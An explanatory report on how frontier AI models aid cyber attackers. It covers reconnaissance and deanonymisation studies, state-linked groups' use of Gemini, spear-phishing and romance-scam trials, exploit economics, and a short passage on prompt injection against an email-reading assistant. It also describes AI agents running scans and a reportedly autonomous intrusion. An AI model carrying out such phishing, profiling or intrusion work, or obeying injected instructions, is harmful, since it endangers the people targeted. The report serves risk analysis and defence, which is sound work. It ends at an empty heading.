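# How Frontier AI Models Help Cyber Attackers: Reconnaissance, Phishing and Software Flaws

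## What does a cyber attack involve, and where can a frontier model help?

A cyber attack is an attempt to enter, damage or steal from computer systems without permission. Criminals mostly do it for money. States do it to gather intelligence or disable an opponent's infrastructure, and some attackers act out of political conviction or curiosity. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The public has had wide access to such models since early 2023, according to a guide for company directors from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Frontier models can write software and reason through long technical problems, which makes them useful to both programmers and people who break into networks. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is notably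 good at finding software flaws, and the announcement prompted new warnings from national cyber agencies.

Most attacks, with or without AI, pass through similar stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. A popular alternative from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven. The order of the stages matters more than their names, and an invented company can illustrate it.

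### An attack on a freight company

Imagine a road-freight company with 200 staff and one IT manager. Customers book through a web page that runs on a small supplier's program. A criminal group wants money and has no particular grudge against the company.

The group begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the company's people and systems. Social media profiles show who works in accounts and who looks after the computers. If the web server still has its default settings, it may reveal what software it runs. Most of this information was always public, but attackers were limited by the time it took to search for it, read it (perhaps in a foreign language) and work out what mattered. According to the UK NCSC guide, the groundwork for an attack on one chosen organisation could take months. A model could do much of the reading and sorting.

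One way to get in is to send a phishing message, which tries to trick someone into revealing a password, opening a file or sending money. The group could send the same crude message to a hundred thousand strangers and hope that a few respond. Or it could try spear phishing, which means tailoring a message to a particular target. For example, it could write only to the freight company's accounts clerk, using the name of a real supplier and the tone of a real invoice. Writing a tailored message used to take hours of work and a good command of the victim's language, but a model could reduce the need for both.

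The group could also get in through a flaw in the booking program. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses it. A flaw with no fix is a zero-day. Once the supplier issues a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, the zero-day becomes a known vulnerability, but it still endangers every customer who has not installed the update. These definitions follow the glossary in the UK NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The older guide uses "vulnerability" more broadly, to include users' mistakes and ordinary features that attackers misuse, such as macros in office documents.

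Say the supplier issued a patch six weeks ago and the IT manager has not installed it. The attackers then need only an exploit for a published flaw, and they may find one ready-made. If the flaw were a zero-day, they would have to discover it and build the exploit themselves. Skill was the main barrier to doing so. In its notice of 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that this work traditionally took "rare expertise, deep system knowledge and significant time", and that many flaws had therefore gone unexploited for years. A model that reads and writes code well could lower that barrier.

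Getting in rarely gives attackers what they want immediately. The clerk's computer holds little of value, so the group looks for passwords and connections that lead further, ideally to an administrator's account and from there to the customer records and backups, while trying to avoid detection. Networks differ, and moving through one used to occupy a skilled person throughout the intrusion, which limited how many victims a gang could handle at once. A model that could run commands, read the results and choose the next step would free some of that person's time.

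The last stage is theft, extortion or disruption, and often a mixture. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them, and many gangs now also threaten to publish copies. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explained why criminals make the same demand of every victim. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.) Nearly everyone wants their files back, whereas finding the particular contract or private message that a company would pay most to protect required a person to read everything, and for most victims that labour cost more than it would earn. A model could do the reading cheaply.

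It is hard to say how much of an attacker's effort each stage takes. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the resources each of the seven stages would need if thirteen famous attacks were repeated without AI tools. On average, "weaponization" (preparing the malicious software or exploit before sending it) took about 36% of the estimated resources, reconnaissance about 19%, delivery about 8%, and installing a lasting foothold about 3%. These are judgements by employees of one company about attacks that the researchers chose for their enormous impact, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. The freight company's attackers would probably put much less effort into preparation, because they can use off-the-shelf tools, which attackers of every level tend to try first, according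 to the UK NCSC guide. Even so, the estimates suggest that saving effort on reconnaissance or exploit development would help a serious attacker more than saving it on delivery, for example.

### The model and the software around it

A model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. To scan a network or check whether a suspected flaw is real, it needs a harness, which is software that plans the work, gives the model tools, checks the results and sometimes coordinates several models. A July update from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that a capable harness running mid-tier models can get results comparable to those of the strongest models. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and a poor score may only mean that the testers built a poor harness.

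A developer's ability to stop misuse also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and run it without the developer's supervision. If the gang attacking the freight company runs such a model itself, no provider can cut off its access partway through the attack.

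### Two senses of a larger attack surface

An organisation's attack surface is every point where an outsider could try to get into its systems. When people say AI expands the attack surface, some mean that it makes existing weaknesses worth attacking, and others mean that AI systems themselves become targets.

The argument about existing weaknesses is economic. Frontier models do not create the flaws they find, as the Australian Signals Directorate pointed out in April; the flaws were there already. What changes is whether anyone would bother with them. Carlini and colleagues set out a simple model for an attacker who wants only money:

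value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose the freight company's booking program has 10,000 users, an attacker can make $5 from each, and a working exploit costs $100,000 in skilled labour. (The sums of money are invented.) The attacker would lose $50,000. A program with ten million users would bring in $50 million at the same rate, and its exploit would cost more, but not a thousand times more. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular software, which kept users of obscure programs safer for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the code. If a model cuts the cost of the exploit to $10,000, attacking the same, unchanged booking program makes a profit of $40,000.

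By the same formula, unreliable models can still be useful to criminals. If a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. A model might also raise the profit per victim by tailoring each demand. Until now an attacker could either target millions of victims with little effort on each or spend months on one valuable victim. Carlini and colleagues worry that models let attackers combine the two approaches.

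Minor flaws also become more important. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) lists chains of lower-severity vulnerabilities as something attackers may exploit with AI. Such a chain may include a flaw that an IT manager reasonably left until next month to fix.

The formula does not apply to a state that wants one particular ministry's files, because such an attacker does not weigh profit per victim. It also leaves out defenders, who can use the same cheap search to find and remove flaws first. It is most useful for explaining why small organisations with obscure software could lose protection they did not know they had.

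The claim about AI systems as targets is more literal, since these systems add new points of entry. Suppose the freight company installs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and changes their bookings. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker could put instructions into an email, and the assistant might follow them as if they came from the company. The UK NCSC assessment of 2025 lists prompt injection alongside software flaws in AI systems and attacks through suppliers, and notes that organisations increasingly connect AI to their data and to the technology that runs physical equipment. A company that uses no AI avoids this exposure, but attackers can still use AI to look for old flaws in its systems.

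### Four claims that evidence can support

Evidence in this field can support a claim about capability (a model can do something in a test), about uplift (the model improves what a person can do), about use (attackers have used it) or about harm (more damage has followed). Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in some runs. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in its update of 30 April that the simulated network had no active defenders and no alerting. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review, defines capability through tasks and benchmarks because researchers can measure those, and warns that the results are not estimates of how likely real incidents are.

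Nor does a capable model necessarily make a given person more dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the gain over what the person could already do with conventional tools, such as a search engine. To measure it, they argue, a study needs people working without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their proposed measure is a ratio:

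U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If novices break into two of ten practice systems unaided and six with a model, U is 3. If the model-only group also breaks into six, the gain comes from the model, and the novices have contributed nothing beyond starting it. An expert who already breaks into nine of the ten has little room to improve on this test, so the same model can give large uplift to one person and almost none to another. If unaided novices break into none but succeed with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning sign in itself, because people who posed no threat can now do the task.

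But counting successes can leave out part of the gain. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. For example, an expert who becomes no more skilled by using a model may still be able to attack five companies in the time it used to take to attack one.

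Uplift in an experiment does not show that criminals have adopted the tool. They may have older methods that work well enough, or worry that the developer is watching. Attackers can also use AI without gaining any new ability. In November 2026 the UK NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), published in The Record. The agency added that the tools the AI agents were using offered only what a typical attacker could already get. It described gains in speed, scale and persistence, along with lower costs, which is throughput uplift.

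Harm is the hardest to establish, because it requires some idea of what would have happened without AI. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning is evidence that attackers use AI, but the same groups might have attacked the same organisations with older tools. In that case, AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total stayed flat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but called its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain. Recorded attacks can also increase because defenders get better at detecting them.

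### Where the evidence comes from

Developers know their own models best and can see how customers misuse them, but they also have products to sell. This could bias their accounts in either direction, since alarming test results make a model look powerful and reassuring ones help justify releasing it. Vaccaro and colleagues criticised uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

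Government testers such as AISI don't sell models, but they need developers' cooperation to test models before release. An institute set up to study a danger also has some incentive to see it as important.

Intelligence agencies see attacks that never become public. The UK NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment that looks ahead to 2028, combines classified intelligence with material from industry, academia and open sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified evidence. These agencies want organisations to protect themselves, and an overstated warning usually does the agencies less harm than a missed one. Because they also consult developers, agreement between an agency and a developer is weaker corroboration than it looks. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, thanked Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, for their consultation on its July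 update.

Security firms have some of the best records of real attacks because they investigate break-ins, though mainly those affecting their own clients. They also sell protection against the threat they describe. Academics tend to publish their methods in more detail than the others do, but striking results are easier to publish than dull ones. Academic research also overlaps with developers' research. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities.

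## Do AI models make it easier to study a target?

Attackers targeting the freight company would research its people (who approves payments, for example) and its systems (which machines are exposed to the internet). Most information about people is ordinary text, which software handled poorly before language models. Attackers already had good tools for probing computers.

### Research on people

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from the posts of real users of Reddit, a discussion site. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. They cost about 1/100 as much as people doing the same task and took 1/240 of the time. But knowing such attributes, for example that a user is a well-paid man in Leeds, does not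 tell an attacker who the user is.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to connect accounts under invented names to real people. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%, and between 72% and 90% of its answers were right.

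These users had openly said who they were, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most accounts under invented names would be much harder to identify. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They could not be certain because they had no answer key.

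Two sets of posts are much easier to link to the same person if that person posts a lot. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them up again. While keeping 90% of their answers right, they could match 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

False matches are harder to judge, because they depend on whether the person is there to be found. In one test, Lermen and colleagues looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, they found 45.1% of the accounts, against 0.1% for an older statistical method. But all 987 people did have an account in the pool, which a real attacker could not assume. The paper gives a formula for the share of answers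 that are right:

precision = (m × h) ÷ (m × h + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of people who have an account in the pool. The attacker matches a share h of these people to the right account and a share w to the wrong one. The attacker also names an account for a share f of the people who have none in the pool.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that h is 45% and w and f are both 1%. If everyone the attacker looks for has an account, 98% of the answers are right. If the attacker looks for 10,000 people and only 100 of them have an account, the attacker gets 45 right answers and 100 wrong ones, 99 of them about people without an account. Precision falls to 31%.

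An attacker can require more confidence in each match and accept fewer matches. From a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, their method would still find about 9% of those people, with 90% of its answers correct. By their formula, that requires no more than about one false match per million people without a matching account. The test included 5,000 such people, far too few to establish so low a rate.

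Criminals can tolerate many of these errors, because a false match may waste only one phishing message. The same error could ruin a police investigation.

Phishers also don't usually need to identify anonymous users, since the accounts clerk probably lists her job under her own name. Doing so would help if, for example, the IT manager had used a false name to ask a technical forum about a fault in the booking program. Compiling a profile of a known person is easier and closer to what a phisher needs. In a spear-phishing trial that Lermen and colleagues cite, automated profiles were comprehensive for 88% of targets.

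This is good evidence that models can study targets at low cost, but weaker evidence of uplift, because the experiments did not compare attackers with and without a model on the same task. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but the investigator's time is an estimate.

### What Google has seen state-linked groups research

Evidence of real use comes mainly from Google, because state-linked hackers use its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, published its first report on this in January 2025. More than ten Iran-backed groups were using Gemini, and Chinese groups were the second-heaviest users, according to the National Law Review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* reported that one group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. These figures cover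 only Gemini, so the ranking may differ for AI use overall. The Iranian groups researched targets including defence experts, foreign governments and individual dissidents. Google concluded that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume" rather than do anything new.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described five groups that had used Gemini to study targets.

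| Group | Linked to | What it researched | Later attack that Google described |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | Unknown | Email addresses and account credentials | Phishing against all the same accounts, focused on Ukraine and the defence sector |
| Temp.HEX | China | Individuals, including some in Pakistan, and separatist organisations | Similar targets in Pakistan, with no direct link to the research |
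| APT42 | Iran | Official email addresses and targets' possible business partners | No specific attack |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Security and defence companies, their technical jobs and salaries | No specific attack |
| APT31 | China | Weaknesses in the systems of particular US targets | No specific attack |

Google linked research to a later attack on the same accounts only in the case of UNC6418. It did not report whether the phishing worked, or whether an ordinary search engine would have found the same addresses.

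In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a suspected China-linked attacker who used Gemini for initial research on targets and for help with unfamiliar cloud systems. The May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that attackers were asking models who worked under whom in the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of its user. In September 2026, Google reported that a Chinese group it calls Basin Castle had used models to profile high-value targets, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026).

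Google could see what these users typed into Gemini, connect some accounts to groups it already tracked, and sometimes observe the phishing that followed. Attackers' carelessness helped. For instance, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that the Iranian group Temp.Zagros gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Careless attackers are easier to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in the published cases.

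Gemini's records do not show what attackers ask other companies' models or models they run themselves. For example, the China-linked group UNC6508 hosted a model inside cloud systems it had broken into, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google's later editions also cover tools from other companies, and its May 2026 edition drew on investigations of break-ins. The reports show that attackers use models but do not measure how much the models help, because even a complete record of prompts would not reveal how long the research would have taken without one.

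### Research on systems

Attackers can find computers exposed to the internet without AI. Scanning programs have done this for decades, and since 2009 people have been able to look up scan results on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Such a scan would find the freight company's booking page.

Any gain would come from interpreting scan results. A large scan returns far more than a person can read, and most of it is useless to an attacker. Ordinary software can compare version numbers with lists of known vulnerabilities, but it is much worse at recognising that an obscure machine is a forgotten test server holding real customer records, or that it belongs to a company able to pay a ransom. A model could read the results and put the most promising ones first.

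Researchers could measure this by giving the same scan results to a model, conventional software and an experienced tester, then counting how many of each one's top ten choices were real weak points. Google's accounts include no such comparison. In the May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cyber security platform. The agents kept a record of the target's attack surface and decided which existing scanning tools to use next. Google took this as a sign that attackers could search for weaknesses on a larger scale with little human oversight. It did not say how much time the agents saved or how their choices compared with those of a person or a simple script.

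ITPro reported a more suggestive criminal case, in which an AI agent managed the scanning for a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Scripts could already scan quickly, so the speed alone does not show what the model added. But the agent also fixed problems as they arose, work that would otherwise have needed a person.

### Was reconnaissance ever the bottleneck?

Some evidence supports the claim that AI already helps attackers most with reconnaissance. According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, AI has made attackers more productive especially in the early phases of an attack, including reconnaissance, phishing and similar deception, and writing malicious software. In Google's May 2026 edition, attackers most commonly used language models for research and troubleshooting.

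How often people use a tool for a task is a poor guide to how much it helps them. Google noted that ordinary users also use models mostly for research and troubleshooting. Recruiters and salespeople ask about a company's staff too, so an attacker's questions look innocent and a model is unlikely to refuse them. The UK NCSC judged in May 2025 that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to study victims, but expected the most significant development to come from finding and exploiting software flaws.

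The expert estimates that Rodriguez and colleagues gathered also support this conclusion. If a model had done all the reconnaissance in those famous attacks without using any of the attackers' resources, it would have saved about 19% of the total. A model that only halved the work of preparing the malicious software or exploit would have saved 18%.

Newer evidence further weakens the claim that reconnaissance is the main benefit of AI to attackers. Google's earlier reports mostly described AI speeding up work that people directed. In November 2026, Google reported an attack that it believes ran without a person at any stage, from finding the vulnerability to the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Reconnaissance may have looked like the main benefit partly because earlier models were less able to carry out the other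 stages of an attack.

The answer also depends on the attacker, because opportunists never needed to study their victims much. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers most often got in through exploits (32%), while email phishing accounted for 6%. In ransomware cases, they most often got in through an earlier compromise (30%). Some groups infect as many organisations as they can and then pass the access to others, so nobody has to research a particular company before the break-in. These figures cover only attacks that Mandiant investigated, and they predate the strongest current models.

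Careful study matters more to spies because they cannot easily switch to another victim, and they have the staff to do it. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told CyberScoop that some espionage groups may not want the speed of AI agents if it makes their operations easier to detect, and that small criminal groups would gain more on average. His point about detection applies to scanning and break-ins, but reading public profiles leaves no trace on the victim's network. That may be one reason state-linked groups were willing to use Gemini for it.

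Small criminal groups probably have the most to gain from cheaper research on people. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, one search for each of the freight company's 200 employees would cost $200 to $800 in total. A gang that could never have justified spending weeks reading about one freight company might well pay that. Estimates based on famous attacks miss this effect because they leave out attacks that nobody attempted when research cost too much.

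## Does AI make phishing more persuasive, or only cheaper?

A gang that has profiled everyone at the freight company still has to get one of them to act on a message. A model might help by writing more convincingly, tailoring each message to its reader or translating it. It might also produce messages in bulk, or keep a conversation going after the first reply. Trials on people show that AI makes tailored phishing far cheaper, and that tailored emails draw more clicks than generic ones. But in the largest trial of tailored emails, a skilled person did much better than the models.

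### The 2024 trial

The best-known figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field, and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers explained only afterwards that they had imitated phishing emails and tracked who clicked. A university ethics board had approved this deception.

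The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of email. The counts below follow from the percentages they reported.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic spam, lightly adapted | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Tailored by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

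The AI system searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email, all for about four cents. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants had made the search easier by stating their affiliation and field. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target, compared with less than three minutes to correct the AI's work.

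### How much 101 people can show

The AI's emails beat the generic spam by 42 percentage points and tied with the experts' email. With about 25 people in each group, luck could account for part of either result. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p is the share of a group that clicked and n is the number of people in it. For the AI's emails against generic spam:

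(0.538 − 0.115) ± 1.96 × √(0.00956 + 0.00393) = 0.423 ± 0.228

The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 65 points. That whole range is well above zero, so there is firm evidence of an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

The same calculation gives −0.003 ± 0.277 for the AI's emails compared with the experts' email, so the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points worse than the experts to 27 points better. A method better suited to small groups gives 17 to 61 points for the comparison with spam and 26 points either way for the comparison with experts. The data fit Heiding and colleagues' statement that the AI performed "on par with human experts", but they would also fit a large difference in either direction. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take more than 750 people per group.

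Even with more participants, the trial would not have compared AI tailoring with human tailoring, because the experts wrote one email for everyone in their group while the AI tailored each of its emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) also reported a mistake in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally extended over the rest of the text. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference may be due to chance, but it makes the experts' 54% click rate an even less reliable benchmark.

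### A trial on 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The test was part of the university's mandatory security training, so employees did not give informed consent and could not withdraw. The elected staff council approved the training, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously. A week before the first phishing emails, all employees received a notice about the training without its dates.

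The researchers found public information about 4,010 of the employees. They used small open-weight models to write tailored emails to most of these employees, and a senior researcher wrote tailored emails to 100. Other employees got a generic email written by a person or a model. The table includes only delivered emails.

| Email | Clicks by people with public information | Clicks by people without |
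|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | Not sent |
| Tailored by a researcher | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | Not sent |
| Generic, written by a model | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, written by people | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Czybik and colleagues found that, among people with public information about them, 10.4% clicked on emails tailored by models and 5.9% clicked on generic ones. Tailoring therefore raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points, or nearly 80%, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 6.8 points. The study's headline comparison, in which tailoring almost tripled the click rate from 3.9% to 10.0%, overstates the effect. Most of the people who got generic emails in that comparison had no public information about them, and such people clicked less on the same generic emails. The comparison among people with public information is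 fairer because the researchers chose at random which of them would get a generic email.

Better wording on its own seems to have added little. Across all recipients, 3.7% clicked on the model's generic email and 4.1% on the human one. This time the interval is narrow, from 1.6 points worse for the model to 0.9 points better. However, the two emails used different pretexts, and the researchers had picked the best of the model's three drafts. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of phishing that appears to come from inside the recipient's organisation, also reported broadly similar results for human and AI writing, although AI did better in one scenario. This is not very surprising, because a gang needs only one good generic email, which it can write once or copy.

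The researcher who wrote tailored emails by hand had the same information as the models, and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person. The group was small, but the click rate for the researcher's emails was probably between 17% and 34%, clearly above the rate for the models' emails. Czybik and colleagues review an earlier study of 112 people, in which emails by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44% and emails that people wrote using psychological techniques had rates of up to 79%.

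These results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. The Braunschweig study used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few consenting people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the models used in the 2024 trial, are also long out of date.

More information did not make the models' emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% among people with short profiles and 6.3% among those with the longest. Emails based on long profiles tended to reuse fewer concrete details, which may have made them vaguer. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email. They clicked slightly less often on the generic emails too, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

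### Older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written phishing on 108 older Americans. The volunteers came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They agreed to join a study of email behaviour and were unpaid, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management (2025). Each received one to three emails.

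Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails. The trial shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but it doesn't measure uplift because no group received human-written emails. In the 2024 trial, more than half of the students who received AI-written emails clicked, but this doesn't show that older people are more careful, because the emails were different. The students were offered research work that matched their interests, whereas the older volunteers received general-purpose messages. The older volunteers also knew that the study was about email and got several messages within days, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more cautious.

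### Translation, conversation and voices

Email trials measure one message at a time, but many frauds depend on weeks of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, for example, the scammer builds a friendship or romance before steering the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat over WhatsApp for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent posing as one. Participants had agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online, and learned about the AI afterwards.

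On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

This study comes closest so far to showing that AI can be more persuasive than people, but it was tiny. The percentages amount to about ten people against four, after ten of the 32 who enrolled had dropped out. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs, so they were probably less practised and less motivated than real scammers. An always attentive AI may have an advantage over busy staff that it would not have over professionals.

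Real scammers already use models for parts of these conversations. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish the tone of messages, draft replies from the chat history and translate, which let them approach victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. Translation could matter a great deal to a gang that could not otherwise write to its victims, but none of these trials measured its effect separately.

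The insiders had not seen a model run a whole scam. Trafficked workers still cost less than access to models, and the gangs left the final request for money to their most skilled people.

Attackers can also use cloned voices to deceive people over the phone. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) found that participants in listening tests took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about four out of five cases. They recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about three out of five. In an actual fraud, the caller also has to answer questions and know things that the real person would know, but the victim isn't listening for a fake and may be in a hurry.

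### Cheap messages and the price of a click

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what phishing earns. Rearranged, their model is:

profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) ÷ t − w

A successful attack brings in m. The chance that the recipient clicks is p, and the chance that a click leads to money is q. Each email costs C in fees and takes t hours of work, and w is what the attacker could earn per hour in an ordinary job.

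The researchers set m at $136, an industry estimate, and q at 2.35%, the median rate at which legitimate marketing converts clicks. Assuming a global average wage, tailored AI phishing earns $98 an hour and the experts' phishing earns $1.20. The click rates were almost the same, so nearly all of this gap comes from the working time they allowed per email, which was one minute for AI and 30 minutes for experts.

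But the experts had written a single email for their whole group. If their 30 minutes are spread over 24 recipients, each email takes 75 seconds, and the same formula gives the experts about $80 an hour. The advantage of AI therefore depends heavily on how varied the targets are. One invitation to join a research project suited a group of students and academics, but the freight company's drivers, clerks and IT manager would probably need different messages. The researchers also allowed 15 minutes for every piece of generic spam, though spammers can send the same text to millions of people. Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is best read as comparing AI with people who tailor every message, in large campaigns against varied targets.

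Writing by hand to all 4,010 people with public information in the Braunschweig data, at seven minutes each, would take almost 12 working weeks. At the researcher's click rate, those emails would produce about 970 clicks. The models wrote the same number of emails in about 50 hours of computing for roughly $120, and at their click rate would get around 415 clicks. Most criminals would accept fewer clicks to avoid weeks of writing.

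Those extra clicks might not matter much in an attack on the freight company alone, because the gang may need only one. If the company's 200 staff behaved like the university's, a generic email would already get about 12 clicks, and an AI-tailored one about 21. Tailoring matters more if the gang needs a particular person, such as the accounts clerk, because the gang can't make up for a low click rate by writing to more people. Tailoring the email would then still be worth seven minutes of a skilled person's time.

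### A click is not a compromise

After clicking, a victim usually still has to enter a password, open a file or send money, and some people become suspicious when they see the next page. The attacker then has to get past any other protections. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but the link led only to an explanation of the study.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often clicks turn into losses, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed that rate, q, from marketing. Their estimate of the hourly profit from AI phishing rises from $21 at their lowest value of q to $342 at their highest. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* is more informative on this point because it counts how many people entered data as well as how many clicked. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reported on an analysis of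 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked credentials and reports to the security team as well as clicks. Reports matter because one employee's report can help the security team remove the same email from everyone else's inbox.

Click rates also vary more between settings than between human and AI writers. Human-written emails had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0% in two earlier training exercises at Braunschweig. Czybik and colleagues review another study, of almost 37,000 people, in which AI-written emails had click rates above 30% at some organisations, particularly smaller ones. The 54% click rate from 2024 is therefore a poor forecast for any given workplace.

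Data from real attacks do not settle whether AI has increased losses. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) cites a finding that AI had produced 4.7% of 386,000 malicious phishing emails analysed in 2024. That share is out of date, and it is hard to tell from a finished email whether a model wrote it. Loss figures don't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. For instance, the nearly $4.9 billion that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing in 2024 covers all online fraud.

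Sources disagree even about how important phishing is as a way into organisations. In Mandiant's investigations, it accounted for only 6% of break-ins, but Czybik and colleagues cite a report linking spear phishing to 66% of data breaches. That report came from Barracuda Networks, which sells email protection.

### Defences that work when the message is convincing

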